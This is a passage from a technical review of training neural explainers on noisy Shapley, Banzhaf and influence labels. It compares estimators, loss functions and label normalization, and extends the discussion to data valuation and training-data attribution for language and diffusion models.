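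| Orders per label | Examples, labels only | Error | Examples, training included | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0101 | 5,000 | 0.0204 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0111 | 909 | 0.0124 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0202 | 196 | 0.0211 |

With training included, one order per label is almost as bad as 50, because half the budget goes to training. The best choice is about nine. More generally, if training on an example costs as much as $c$ orders, the error is lowest at

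$$k = \sqrt{\frac{Bc}{d+1}} - c,$$

or at one order per label if the formula gives less than one. This assumes that the number of epochs stays the same. A larger training set may need fewer epochs, which would favor noisier labels.

The linear model leaves out several things that matter for neural networks:

- Its only error comes from label noise. With exact labels, 100 examples would be enough for perfect predictions. A neural network makes errors on new inputs even when its labels are exact, and more examples usually reduce them, which is a reason to prefer many noisy labels.
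- It assumes that labels are unbiased for every $k$. KernelSHAP's bias is largest when it has few samples, and with fewer than 195 it cannot determine the scores for 196 patches at all. This is a reason not to make the labels too noisy.
- It requires more examples than coefficients. Covert and colleagues' explainer has 105 million parameters, far more than it has training images, and relies on pretraining and early stopping to avoid memorizing its labels.

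Covert and colleagues leave the choice between many noisy labels and fewer accurate ones to future research. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some indirect evidence. When they increased training on the bankruptcy data from 100 to 1,500 epochs, with new labels in each epoch, the average distance from the reference Shapley values fell from 0.152 to 0.094. If label noise had been the only source of error, 15 times as many labels should have reduced the distance by a factor of nearly four. Most of the remaining error must have another cause, so more queries on the same companies would help little.

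Additional inputs helped more on the small Iris dataset, where Zhang and colleagues trained each explainer until it stopped improving. The distance fell from 0.577 with 5 flowers to 0.144 with 20, 0.052 with 60 and 0.033 with 120. On CIFAR-10, the insertion score rose from 0.532 with 4% of the images to 0.736 with 16%, but only to 0.755 with all of them. Using more than eight subsets per image at each step didn't help. None of these experiments kept the total number of queries fixed, so they can't settle whether it is better to add inputs or to label the existing ones more accurately. They do suggest that once labels are reasonably good, adding inputs helps more, up to a point that depends on the data.

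In practice, one can label a small batch both ways, train two explainers, and compare them on the same noisy validation labels.

### Better estimators from 2025 and 2026

Better Shapley estimators make training labels less noisy, but they also reduce the computation needed to produce explanations directly. Many of them draw subsets in complementary pairs. In the toy model, the subset {1} suggests a score of 1 for feature 1. Its complement {2, 3} accounts for the whole output of 1.5, which suggests a score of 0. KernelSHAP's fit gives 0.5, the exact Shapley value. Adding the pair {3} and {1, 2} gives feature 3 its correct score of 0.5, and the required sum then determines feature 2's score, so four subsets are enough to recover all three Shapley values exactly.

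*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains why pairing each subset with its complement works. The Shapley values depend only on the differences $f(x_S) - f(x_{D \setminus S})$ between the model's outputs on the two. Pairing isolates these differences, so the regression doesn't have to fit the rest of the model's behavior. The paper also introduces OddSHAP, which uses decision trees to find the most important interactions between features and then fits only those that affect the Shapley values.

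LeverageSHAP, by Musco and Witter, keeps KernelSHAP's linear fit but samples every subset size with equal probability, whereas KernelSHAP favors very small and very large subsets. The number of queries required for Musco and Witter's guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of features. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the guarantee to fits that include interactions.

The best estimator depends heavily on the target model. The table shows some mean squared errors from the OddSHAP benchmark, in millionths, for an image classifier with 16 large patches (1,705 queries) and a tree-based model of breast-cancer records with 30 features (2,281 queries).

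| Estimator | Image classifier | Cancer records |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 120 | 110 |
| LeverageSHAP | 35 | 32 |
| Regression-adjusted sampling with trees | 10 | 300 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 4.2 |
| Fractional factorial design | 530 | 0.64 |

The factorial design queries a fixed set of subsets and assumes that groups of five or more features never interact. This assumption seems nearly true of the cancer model, where the design has by far the lowest error, but it is false for the image classifier. The resulting error is a bias, so an explainer trained on these labels would learn it.

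Other accurate estimators have the same problem when queries are scarce. With fewer than 10 queries per feature, OddSHAP skips its final fit and returns the Shapley values of its decision trees, which can be wrong however many samples the trees are trained on. For 196 patches, this affects any label computed from fewer than 1,960 queries, including labels from 512. LeverageSHAP is biased too, though probably not by much. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that on the order of $d \log^2 d$ samples for LeverageSHAP, and $d \log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP, are enough for the zero-mean part of the error to dominate. The constants are unknown, so we can't tell from this whether 512 is enough.

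For training labels, the linear version of Witter and colleagues' cross-fitted estimator looks like the safest choice. It has no bias, and its average error was only 17% higher than LeverageSHAP's at 40 queries per feature. Their tree version was 3.4 times more accurate than LeverageSHAP with the same number of queries, but it does worse than KernelSHAP when queries are very scarce.

In *SIM-Shapley*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) solve KernelSHAP's fit in small batches and combine each new result with the previous estimate. They report up to 85% less computing time when measuring which features matter across a whole dataset. For single predictions of a bicycle-rental model, the time fell by a third, from 12.6 to 8.5 seconds. Like SGD-Shapley, the method starts from zero and moves gradually, and it adds a penalty that can also pull the scores away from the solution. Fan and colleagues consider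 the bias negligible, partly because the scores correlate closely with those of standard methods. But shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so anyone using these scores as labels should also check their size.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the outputs so far, then queries the pair of subsets that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version took so long to choose subsets that it was practical only for very slow target models. ShapleyOG cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. For the same total time, it beats estimators with fixed sampling schemes when each query takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are enough. ViT-Base usually takes milliseconds per image on a modern graphics card, so the method is more useful for slower models.

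### When training an explainer pays

The Imagenette explainer took as much compute as about 6.7 million queries, including 25 epochs of training and the validation labels. If it is as accurate on new images as on its training images, each prediction replaces 20,000 KernelSHAP samples, and the explainer uses less total compute than KernelSHAP after about 340 images.

Better estimators raise that number. In Witter and colleagues' benchmark, LeverageSHAP had about half KernelSHAP's error, and the tree version had less than a sixth. If these ratios also held for 196 patches and error were inversely proportional to the number of queries, the break-even points would be as follows.

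| Direct method with the explainer's accuracy | Queries per image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 20,000 | 340 |
| LeverageSHAP | 10,400 | 640 |
| Regression-adjusted sampling with trees | 3,100 | 2,200 |

The last row is probably too high, because 3,100 queries are only 16 per patch and the tree version needs many queries to reach its full advantage. The table also assumes that the explainer keeps its original KernelSHAP labels. With better labels, it would take less compute to train. But the new estimators improve most on KernelSHAP when they have dozens of queries per feature, and the labels in this experiment used fewer than three, so for now the estimators help direct computation more than amortization.

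Even a break-even point of 2,200 images is low for a service that explains every prediction, and far below the 36,000 to 126,000 texts that Schwarzenberg and colleagues' explainers needed. Much of the difference comes from their Shapley labels, which used 20 random orders per text, whereas 512 samples amount to fewer than three orders over 196 patches. For a researcher with a few hundred images and no plans to explain more, computing the scores directly is still better, preferably with one of the newer estimators.

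## How the loss function and the scale of the labels change what is learned

When noisy labels for the same input differ, the loss function determines which single prediction is best. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the labels, which is why unbiased noise can cancel. With other losses, the best prediction can be different.

### Averages, medians and Bregman divergences

Suppose a model outputs 1 if any of three features is present. When all three are present, a label computed from one random order gives full credit to the feature that comes first, so the label is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) with equal probability. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, and predicting them minimizes squared error. But the median label for each feature is 0, so predicting (0, 0, 0) minimizes absolute error. The absolute error summed over the features is then 1, compared with 4/3 for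 the Shapley values.

Forcing the scores to add up to 1 does not solve the problem. All non-negative scores with that sum have the same absolute error, 4/3, so (1, 0, 0) is as good as the right answer. Averaging more orders per label helps because it moves the median toward the mean. With ten orders, the median is 0.3. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, gives a result between those of squared and absolute error. If it switches at an error of 0.5, the best prediction from one-order labels is 0.25 per feature. Such robust losses are useful when extreme labels are mistakes, but here a label of 1 is a valid sample that must be counted in full to get the right average.

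Squared error is not the only loss that recovers the average. For any smooth, strictly convex function $F$, the Bregman divergence from a label $\tilde a$ to a prediction $a$ is

$$D_F(\tilde a, a) = F(\tilde a) - F(a) - \nabla F(a)^\top (\tilde a - a).$$

This is the gap between $F$ at the label and a straight-line extrapolation from the prediction. Choosing $F(a) = \|a\|^2$ gives squared error, and $F(a) = \sum_i a_i \log a_i$ gives the KL divergence between two sets of shares. If $\bar a$ is the average label, then

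$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_F(\tilde a, a)\big] = D_F(\bar a, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_F(\tilde a, \bar a)\big].$$

The last term does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is $\bar a$, just as with squared error. Conversely, under mild conditions, any loss for which the best prediction is always the average must be a Bregman divergence.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence changes the best prediction. Under KL(prediction ‖ label), the best prediction is the geometric mean of the labels, rescaled to add up to 1. For two equally likely labels (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), this is (0.75, 0.25), whereas KL(label ‖ prediction) gives their average, (0.7, 0.3). With the one-order labels above, KL(prediction ‖ label) is infinite for every prediction, because each label contains zeros.

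Two Bregman losses can still produce different explainers if the network cannot match the average label on every input, because they weight the remaining errors differently. Suppose the correct shares are (0.99, 0.01) for one input and (0.5, 0.5) for another, and the network predicts (0.999, 0.001) and (0.59, 0.41). The squared error of the second prediction is 100 times that of the first, but the KL divergences are nearly equal, at 0.014 for the first and 0.016 for the second. Squared error gives little weight to mistakes in small scores, even when the mistakes are large relative to the scores.

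### When a few large labels dominate

Covert and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained explainers to predict Banzhaf values and LIME scores for Imagenette photographs. To compute the Banzhaf labels, they ran the classifier on random subsets of each photograph's 196 patches, including each patch with probability one half. A patch's score was the average output with the patch minus the average output without it, so every query contributed to all 196 scores.

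The explainer's predictions had a lower squared error than these labels, as the theory predicts. But they correlated less well with the reference scores, so they were worse at showing which patches mattered most. The pattern was the same with LIME scores. Most images had very small scores and a few had much larger ones, so the network could reduce its loss by fitting those few and predicting roughly zero for the rest.

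An explainer can have a lower squared error than its training labels and still rank worse. Suppose the scores have length 1 for one image and 0.01 for 99 others, and that every label is off by 30% of that length. The labels' squared errors add up to 0.091. An explainer that is off by 10% on the first image and predicts zero for the others has a total squared error of 0.020, but it provides no ranking for those 99 images. Multiplying all the labels by the same constant would not help, because the relative sizes of these errors would stay the same.

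Shapley values vary less in scale than Banzhaf values because of efficiency, the requirement that an image's scores add up to a given total $s$. With $d$ patches, the vector of scores must then have a length of at least $|s|/\sqrt d$, which is $|s|/14$ for 196 patches. Banzhaf values have no such minimum. They measure what a patch adds when about half the others are present, when the classifier is often already certain. If any one of ten patches is enough to identify an object, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512. In a second image, a single patch might be decisive and have a score of 1 under either method. An explainer that predicts zero for both images has a squared error ten times larger on the second image than on the first for Shapley values, and about 26,000 times larger for Banzhaf values.

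To give every image equal weight, Covert and colleagues rescaled each label to length 1, separately for each class. This made the predicted Banzhaf values correlate better with the reference scores than the labels did. But their squared error was now higher than the labels', and about the same share of scores had the right sign. For LIME, the correlations improved modestly, at least when the labels were noisy. Rescaling also discards the overall size of the scores, as CXPlain's normalization does.

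### Normalizing a noisy label makes it biased

Dividing a label by its own length introduces bias, because the noise affects the length as well as the scores. In the recurring toy model with all features present, the one-order labels are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Both have length 1.118, so they become (0.894, 0, 0.447) and (0, 0.894, 0.447), which average to 0.447 for every feature. The exact Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have length 0.866, so the normalized target is 0.577 for every feature, a difference that no amount of training on the one-order labels would remove.

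Averaging several orders before normalizing reduces the bias. The average normalized score rises to 0.512 with two orders per label and 0.560 with ten. Rescaling the explainer's final predictions to length 1 would remove the error in this example, because all three scores are too small by the same factor.

Normalizing the labels can change the ranking of features. Suppose an oracle returns (4, 0) a quarter of the time and (0, 1) otherwise. The average label is (1, 0.75), which ranks the first feature higher. After normalization the labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.75), which reverses the order. The first feature ranked higher because of the rare large label, and normalization shrinks that label to the same size as the others.

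Covert and colleagues recognize this bias and regard their results as evidence that training can remove some noise in spite of it. One could avoid the bias by leaving the labels alone and weighting the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ w(x)\, \| a(x;\theta) - \tilde a(x) \|^2 \big].$$

A larger weight for images with small scores makes those images count more, but the best prediction for each image is still its average label. The weight can be a noisy estimate, provided it comes from different samples than the label. If both came from the same samples, large labels would get systematically smaller weights and the bias would return. Estimating the scale of each image's scores takes some extra queries. Covert and colleagues tested only the unit-length version.

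### FastSHAP as regression with a different distance

FastSHAP's training loss contains no attribution labels, yet Zhang and colleagues show that it is a form of regression on Shapley values. For each input, FastSHAP draws subsets with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP and penalizes the squared difference between the change in the model's output and the sum of the predicted scores:

$$h(a; x) = \mathbb{E}_S \Big[ \big( f(x_S) - f(x_\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S} a_i \big)^2 \Big].$$

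This expression is quadratic in the scores, so it can be rewritten as a squared distance from its minimizer $\hat a$:

$$h(a; x) = (a - \hat a)^\top Q\, (a - \hat a) + \text{constant}.$$

The entry $Q_{ij}$ is the probability that a random subset contains both feature $i$ and feature $j$. If $Q$ were the identity matrix, the loss would be ordinary squared error.

In the toy model, the minimizer is (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), which is not quite the Shapley value because it adds up to 2.1 instead of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each score corrects the sum and gives the exact Shapley values. Shifting all scores equally to correct the sum works for any model. FastSHAP can apply this correction to the explainer's output during training, whereas Beechey and Şimşek apply it after training.

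Covert and colleagues give a reason to expect this objective to work less well with many features. The amount by which a given error in the scores is guaranteed to raise the loss shrinks toward zero as the number of features grows, so the loss might be nearly minimal even when the error is large.

The guaranteed rise shrinks very slowly, however. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove that if the predictions always have the correct sum, then

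$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a(x;\theta) - \phi(x)\| \le \sqrt{2 H_{d-1}\, (\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values and $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$. This sum grows only logarithmically. The factor $2H_{d-1}$ is 6.0 for 12 features and 11.7 for 196. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), which adds explanations to trained transformers, derives the same factor and notes that it depends only on the number of features.

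Zhang and colleagues' matrix leads to an even stronger conclusion. All the diagonal entries of $Q$ are equal, and so are all the others. If the predictions have the correct sum, their errors add up to zero, and the distance simplifies to

$$h(a; x) - h(\phi; x) = \frac{\|a - \phi\|^2}{2 H_{d-1}}.$$

The loss is ordinary squared error divided by a constant, plus another constant. In the toy model, the prediction (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.08, and its loss is above the minimum by a third of that, about 0.027. The divisor is the same for every input, so it does not change which explainer is best, and a higher learning rate can compensate for it. Covert and colleagues' concern therefore does not apply when the correction is part of training.

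It does apply when the correction comes only afterward. Then $Q$ also penalizes errors in the sum, and for 196 features it weights them about 950 times as heavily as errors that leave the sum unchanged. A network that cannot fit everything will mainly reduce errors in the sum, which the final correction would have removed anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that the choice of matrix made little difference in their experiments, but this can't be true of every matrix, since they allow some that give certain errors zero weight.

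The number of features also affects the noise. When the correction is part of training, a gradient step on one random subset $S$ is equivalent to a smaller regression step toward the label

$$a + 2 H_{d-1} \Big( f(x_S) - f(x_\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S} a_i \Big)\, u_S,$$

where $a$ is the current prediction and $u_S$ is $1 - |S|/d$ for features in the subset and $-|S|/d$ for the rest. SimSHAP's label has almost the same form, but it multiplies $u_S$ by the model's whole output instead of the part that the current prediction fails to explain. FastSHAP's implicit labels therefore become less noisy as the predictions improve. In the toy model, once the predictions are exact, their variance is 1.0, compared with 7.75 for SimSHAP's. With subsets in complementary pairs, it falls to 0, compared with 0.375.

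This noise grows with the number of features. If the unexplained part is about equally large for subsets of all sizes, the variance of a single-subset label is the mean square of the unexplained part times $2H_{d-1}(d-1)$, which is about 66 for $d = 12$ features and 2,300 for $d = 196$. More features therefore require more subsets, but this is also true of SimSHAP's labels, so it is not a reason to choose them over FastSHAP.

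Experiments with 196 patches show no sign that the objective stops working. Covert, Kim and Lee used it to train an explainer, starting from a pretrained vision transformer and correcting the sum during training. The explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with roughly 120,000 queries per image. Explainers trained on noisy labels matched KernelSHAP with only 10,000 to 40,000 queries, though the amount of training and the method of removing patches differed. At equal compute, the two approaches had similar errors. The main contrary evidence is FastSHAP's poor result on restaurant reviews, but memory limited training there to 32 masked copies per text, so the cause could be noise rather than the objective itself.

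### Training on the order of the features

Users often need to know only which features matter most, so one can train the explainer on the ranking and ignore the size of the scores. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learn to Rank* with a method called AHA. Its loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. Here, the deletion score is the classifier's average confidence as pixels are removed from the image in order of importance, and the insertion score is its average confidence as pixels are added in the same order to a blank or blurred image.

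Sorting is an obstacle to training because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero. AHA replaces the sort with a smooth approximation:

1. It averages the explainer's map over a grid of 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 regions, varying the grid so that the explainer does not adapt to one layout.
2. It compares each region's score with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank, and adds random noise to encourage different orderings.
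3. It turns the comparisons into a table of soft assignments, where each region is spread over several ranks, and rescales the rows and columns repeatedly until they all add up to 1.
4. It adds up the assignments to the top ranks to get partly transparent masks, and runs the classifier on the masked images at 16 points along each curve.

In AHA, the gradient passes back through the classifier and the masks to the explainer, so the target model must be differentiable. Regression can use labels from any model that accepts queries.

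This loss is closely related to Shapley values. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features. With exact sorting and equal weights, which Schinagl and colleagues use, training maximizes the average of $f(x_{T_k}) - f(x_{D \setminus T_k})$ over all $k$. If the target model has no interactions among three or more features, each difference equals the sum of the Shapley values of the features in $T_k$ minus the sum for the rest. The best order is then the order of the Shapley values.

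In the toy model, all three Shapley values are equal and every order gives the same loss. The two halves of the loss, taken separately, have different best orders. Deletion is lowest when the redundant pair comes first or last, while insertion is highest when feature 3 comes between the two. Image classifiers have more complicated interactions, so for them the relation between Shapley values and the loss is only approximate.

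Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives some results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, averaged over black, uniformly colored and blurred backgrounds. TIS removes groups of patches, MDA optimizes the deletion and insertion scores separately for each image, and LeGrad uses gradients. The confidence drop is how much confidence the classifier loses when the attribution map dims the less important pixels.

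| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Confidence drop (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA, three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 20.4% | 0.006 |

A single pass of AHA roughly matches MDA's insertion score, beats its deletion score, and is about 850 times as fast. A refined version of AHA, which briefly continues training on the image it is explaining, has the best deletion and insertion scores in the table, but AHA's loss optimizes these quantities. On the confidence drop, which is not part of the loss, TIS does better than even the refined version. With ViT-B/32 as the classifier, however, the refined version has the better confidence drop, at 7.8% against 9.7%.

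These tests included no explainer trained by regression or with FastSHAP's objective. They show that a ranking loss can produce a fast and competitive explainer, but not whether the same network would have ranked the pixels less well if it had learned from noisy Shapley labels.

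## Scoring training examples and context instead of input features

The argument for noisy labels also applies to scores for training examples, which measure how much each example contributed to a model. It requires only an estimate that takes little computation and whose errors average to zero. Scoring training examples takes far more computation than scoring input features, because removing a training example means training the model again.

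### What a training example is worth

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed Data Shapley in 2019, which is the Shapley value with training examples in place of features and the trained model's performance in place of its output. Let $v(T)$ be the performance, such as accuracy on held-out data, of a model trained only on the examples in $T$. In a dataset of $n$ examples, the value of example $i$ is the weighted sum of its contributions $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$, with the same weights as for features.

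Suppose a dataset has three examples, and the first two are near-duplicates. Either one alone raises accuracy by 10 points, adding the other has no further effect, and the third example adds 5 points. This is the toy model on a different scale, so each example is worth 5 points.

Data Shapley scores an example only as a member of one particular dataset. Distributional Data Shapley, from 2020, averages the example's value over random datasets $D$ of $n-1$ other examples:

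$$\psi(z) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[ \text{Data Shapley value of } z \text{ in } D \cup \{z\} \big].$$

If half of these datasets contain one near-duplicate of $z$ and the rest contain none, $z$ is worth 5 points in the datasets with the duplicate and 10 in the others, or 7.5 on average. This average is defined for any example, including one outside the training set, so an explainer can predict it for new data.

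Computing $v(T)$ requires training a model on $T$. The simplest way to get an unbiased label for an example is to draw $k$ random datasets, train a model on each with and without the example, and average the differences in performance. With 50 datasets per label, labeling 10,000 examples takes up to a million training runs. This was feasible for Covert and colleagues only because their target models were logistic regressions, which train quickly. For images, the logistic regressions took compressed features from a pretrained network as input.

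Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm adds examples in random order and saves time by counting the remaining contributions as zero once they become negligible. Covert and colleagues left this shortcut out because it would bias the labels.

The labels are very noisy even without it. The values add up to the total gain in performance, so 10,000 examples are worth at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy each on average. But with 100 held-out examples, as in the experiments on tabular data, accuracy can change only in steps of a full point, so most single differences must be zero and the rest are at least a hundred times too large.

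In 2020 and 2022, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models to predict data values, but they used near-exact labels, which take too many training runs to compute for large datasets.

### Fifty random datasets per label, or five

Covert and colleagues first tried noisy labels on the adult census data and on MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset. The explainer was a small network that took an example's features and output one score for each class. Training used only the score for the example's labeled class. The network started from the weights of a classifier trained on the whole dataset.

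On MiniBooNE, with 1,000 or 10,000 examples, the explainer was more accurate than its training labels for every number of random datasets tested. With 50 random datasets per label, its correlation with the reference values was above 0.9. On both collections, the correlation stayed at about that level as the number of examples grew to 10,000, while the labels became less accurate. With only 250 examples, the explainer was little more accurate than its labels.

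These correlations may somewhat overstate the explainer's accuracy. The experimenters deliberately mislabeled 20% of the training examples, and mislabeled examples tend to have low or negative values. A network that only learned to tell wrong labels from right ones could therefore produce scores that correlate well with the reference values, even if it ranked the correctly labeled examples poorly.

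The image experiment used the distributional version on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and random datasets of 100 to 1,000 images. With only five datasets per label, the labels had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, while the explainer's predictions had a correlation of 0.81. The explainer was nearly as accurate on images it had not trained on, so one could label part of a collection and use the explainer to predict values for the rest.

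The explainer had a much lower squared error than its labels with as few as 1,000 training images, but it needed at least 5,000 to have a better correlation. Squared error is an easy test here because the labels are so noisy. If they are unbiased, a correlation of 0.58 means that their noise has about twice the variance of the true values, since $1/0.58^2 - 1 \approx 2$. Even a network that predicted the same average value for every image would have about half the labels' squared error.

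### Finding mislabeled images better than the target does

Mislabeled examples should have low values, so data values can help find them. The table shows how well the CIFAR-10 scores identified mislabeled images when different shares of the labels were wrong. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled image scores lower than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

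| Scores | 10% mislabeled | 25% mislabeled | 50% mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, 5 datasets | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.815 |
| Direct estimate, 25 datasets | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.943 |
| Direct estimate, 50 datasets | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| Direct estimate, 100 datasets | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.965 |
| Explainer trained on 5-dataset labels | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.972 |

Covert and colleagues attribute the explainer's success largely to its more accurate estimates. That can explain why it beats the labels it was trained on, but not why it beats direct estimates from 100 datasets. If estimates from five datasets have a correlation of 0.58 with the target, the correlation should rise to about 0.81 with 19 datasets and 0.95 with 100. The explainer is about as accurate as a 19-dataset estimate and much less accurate than a 100-dataset estimate, yet it finds more of the mislabeled examples.

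Their second explanation fits this better. The training labels came from logistic regressions on compressed features, which may give similar pictures rather different values for arbitrary reasons. The explainer takes the pictures themselves as input and tends to score similar ones alike, so it may learn "a more generalizable notion of data value" than its labels contain.

If so, some of the explainer's errors make it better at finding wrong labels. The target is an image's value to one particular logistic regression, which is only a proxy for its value as training data. Ranking images by exact scores would probably still find fewer wrong labels than the explainer does, because going from 50 to 100 datasets hardly raises the AUROC. But for someone who has agreed to pay data providers by their Data Shapley values, these errors would make the payments wrong.

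The explainer may have learned to score an image low just because the label doesn't match the picture, since it started as an image classifier and gives a score for every class. An ordinary classifier's confidence in the given label would do something similar without any data values, but the experiment did not include that comparison. One result suggests that the explainer acts partly as a classifier. With 25% of the labels wrong, Covert and colleagues changed the labels of the lowest-scoring images to the class with the highest predicted value, which gave a slightly better model than removing those images.

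### Scores for pairs of examples

Data Shapley measures a training example's contribution to a model's overall performance. Datamodels, a method from 2022, estimates how much training example $i$ affected the prediction for one particular input $x$. It trains many models on random subsets $T$ of the training data, records an output $v_x(T)$ such as the loss on $x$, and fits a linear model that predicts this output from which examples were in $T$. The coefficient for example $i$ is its score. LIME similarly fits a linear model that predicts the output from which input features are present, and uses the coefficients as feature scores.

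The coefficients come from one large fit, which cannot score a new input. Covert and colleagues prove that if each training example enters $T$ independently with probability $q$, the coefficient is also a simple average:

$$\zeta_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[ v_x(T \cup \{i\}) - v_x(T \setminus \{i\}) \big].$$

For $q = 1/2$, this is the Banzhaf value. A few random subsets therefore give an unbiased label for the pair $(i, x)$, and a network given both could learn to predict the score for new inputs. They derived this but did not test it.

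The proof also gives a way to label every pair using the same trained models. Each label is the average over the models of $v_x(T)$ multiplied by $1/q$ if $T$ contains example $i$ and by $-1/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. This saves many training runs, but the errors in the labels are no longer independent. If one model happens to do well on an input $x$, the scores for that input go up for all the examples the model trained on. Training the explainer cannot cancel these shared errors, so this method would need enough different models, no matter how many pairs are labeled.

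### Regressing on influence scores

Retraining a large language model to produce even one label usually takes too much compute, so most labels for these models are approximations. Influence methods typically use gradients to estimate how the model would change if a training example were removed or given less weight.

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes systems from 2024 that use regression to score training examples. The target model computes influence scores for a limited set of examples, and a smaller model learns to predict them for the entire dataset. The target model still has to compute the scores used for training, and these can go out of date because the examples that help a model may change as it trains.

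*Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) also trains a network on computed influence values. Its method, NN-CIFT, replaces language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a network of about 200,000, or 0.0027% as many. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür tested four existing definitions of influence and found that training sets chosen with the predicted values worked as well as those chosen with the computed ones.

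The slides titled *Cheap Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning* report that the network trained on 5% of the data, cut computing time by 77% to 99%, and had a mean squared error of 0.067. Whether that error is small depends on how much the influence values vary. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting their average would give an error of 0.083. The data selection results are better evidence, though they show only that the predictions are accurate enough for that task.

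*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) computes influence precisely for a small set of "landmark" examples and propagates it to the rest. This is closer to interpolation than to training an explainer, despite the name. The method made data selection up to 3.5 times faster.

### Learning the order instead of the values

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered regression in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* but decided against it. To get labels for their method, AirRep, they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on other texts. Each label therefore belongs to a whole subset and a text, not to a single training example. AirRep turns texts into vectors and scores a subset for a given text by how well the subset's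 combined vector matches the text's vector.

AirRep's loss compares two subsets at a time and penalizes incorrect rankings, on the grounds that users mostly want to know which data had the most influence. It gives more weight to pairs whose labels differ more, which matters when the labels are noisy. Suppose noise makes the measured difference between two subsets +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The first subset is better by 0.25 on average, but it ranks lower in three comparisons out of four. If each comparison is weighted by the size of its difference, those favoring the first subset contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the others contribute 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the first subset ranks higher. AirRep's weights differ slightly from this because they ignore very small differences and cap very large ones.

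The main test measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on each test text of fine-tuning the model on 100 new subsets. AirRep averaged 0.26 over four datasets, compared with 0.18 for LoGra, the best gradient-based method, and was about 80 times faster. Most of the advantage came from two datasets. On the other two, AirRep scored 0.21 and 0.15, while LoGra scored 0.20 and 0.15.

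Some of what is missing may be unpredictable because, according to *f-INE*, the same training example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. If the target is the average effect over many runs, this randomness is harmless as long as every label comes from fresh runs instead of reusing one random seed. Logistic regression mostly avoids the problem because its loss has a single minimum.

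Counting the time to make labels and train, AirRep becomes faster overall than LoGra after about 475,000 examples. This is for a version trained on about 100,000 examples, chosen because it just outperforms a smaller LoGra that scores 0.14. The version that scores 0.26 trained on about a hundred times as much data, so it would need far more examples to become faster overall, unless it is reused for many tasks or models. Some reuse is possible, since AirRep still worked well for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

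In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) also use a ranking loss to train TIDE, an attribution method for diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture step by step. The target is how much removing a training image would change these steps near a given generated picture. A gradient-based method estimates this change without retraining, and TIDE learns to rank the training images in the same order from the generator's internal activations.

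TIDE computes new labels for every training batch, as SimSHAP does. It keeps most of the gradient method's accuracy and uses four to five orders of magnitude less computation per generated picture. But it learns any errors from the gradient method's assumption that the effect of removing an image is roughly linear in the change to the model's parameters.

### Training without scores for single examples

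*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts FastSHAP to training data. Its explainer takes a test input and outputs the Shapley value of every training example for the model's confidence on that input. Training the explainer requires no attribution labels, but the loss requires models trained on many random subsets of the training data. To save time, the method can stop training these models after a few epochs or treat groups of examples as units, but both shortcuts change the target somewhat. On a measure the paper introduces, the explainer did 2.5 to 13.1 times as well as the baselines on average. It has one output per training example, so it cannot score examples added later.

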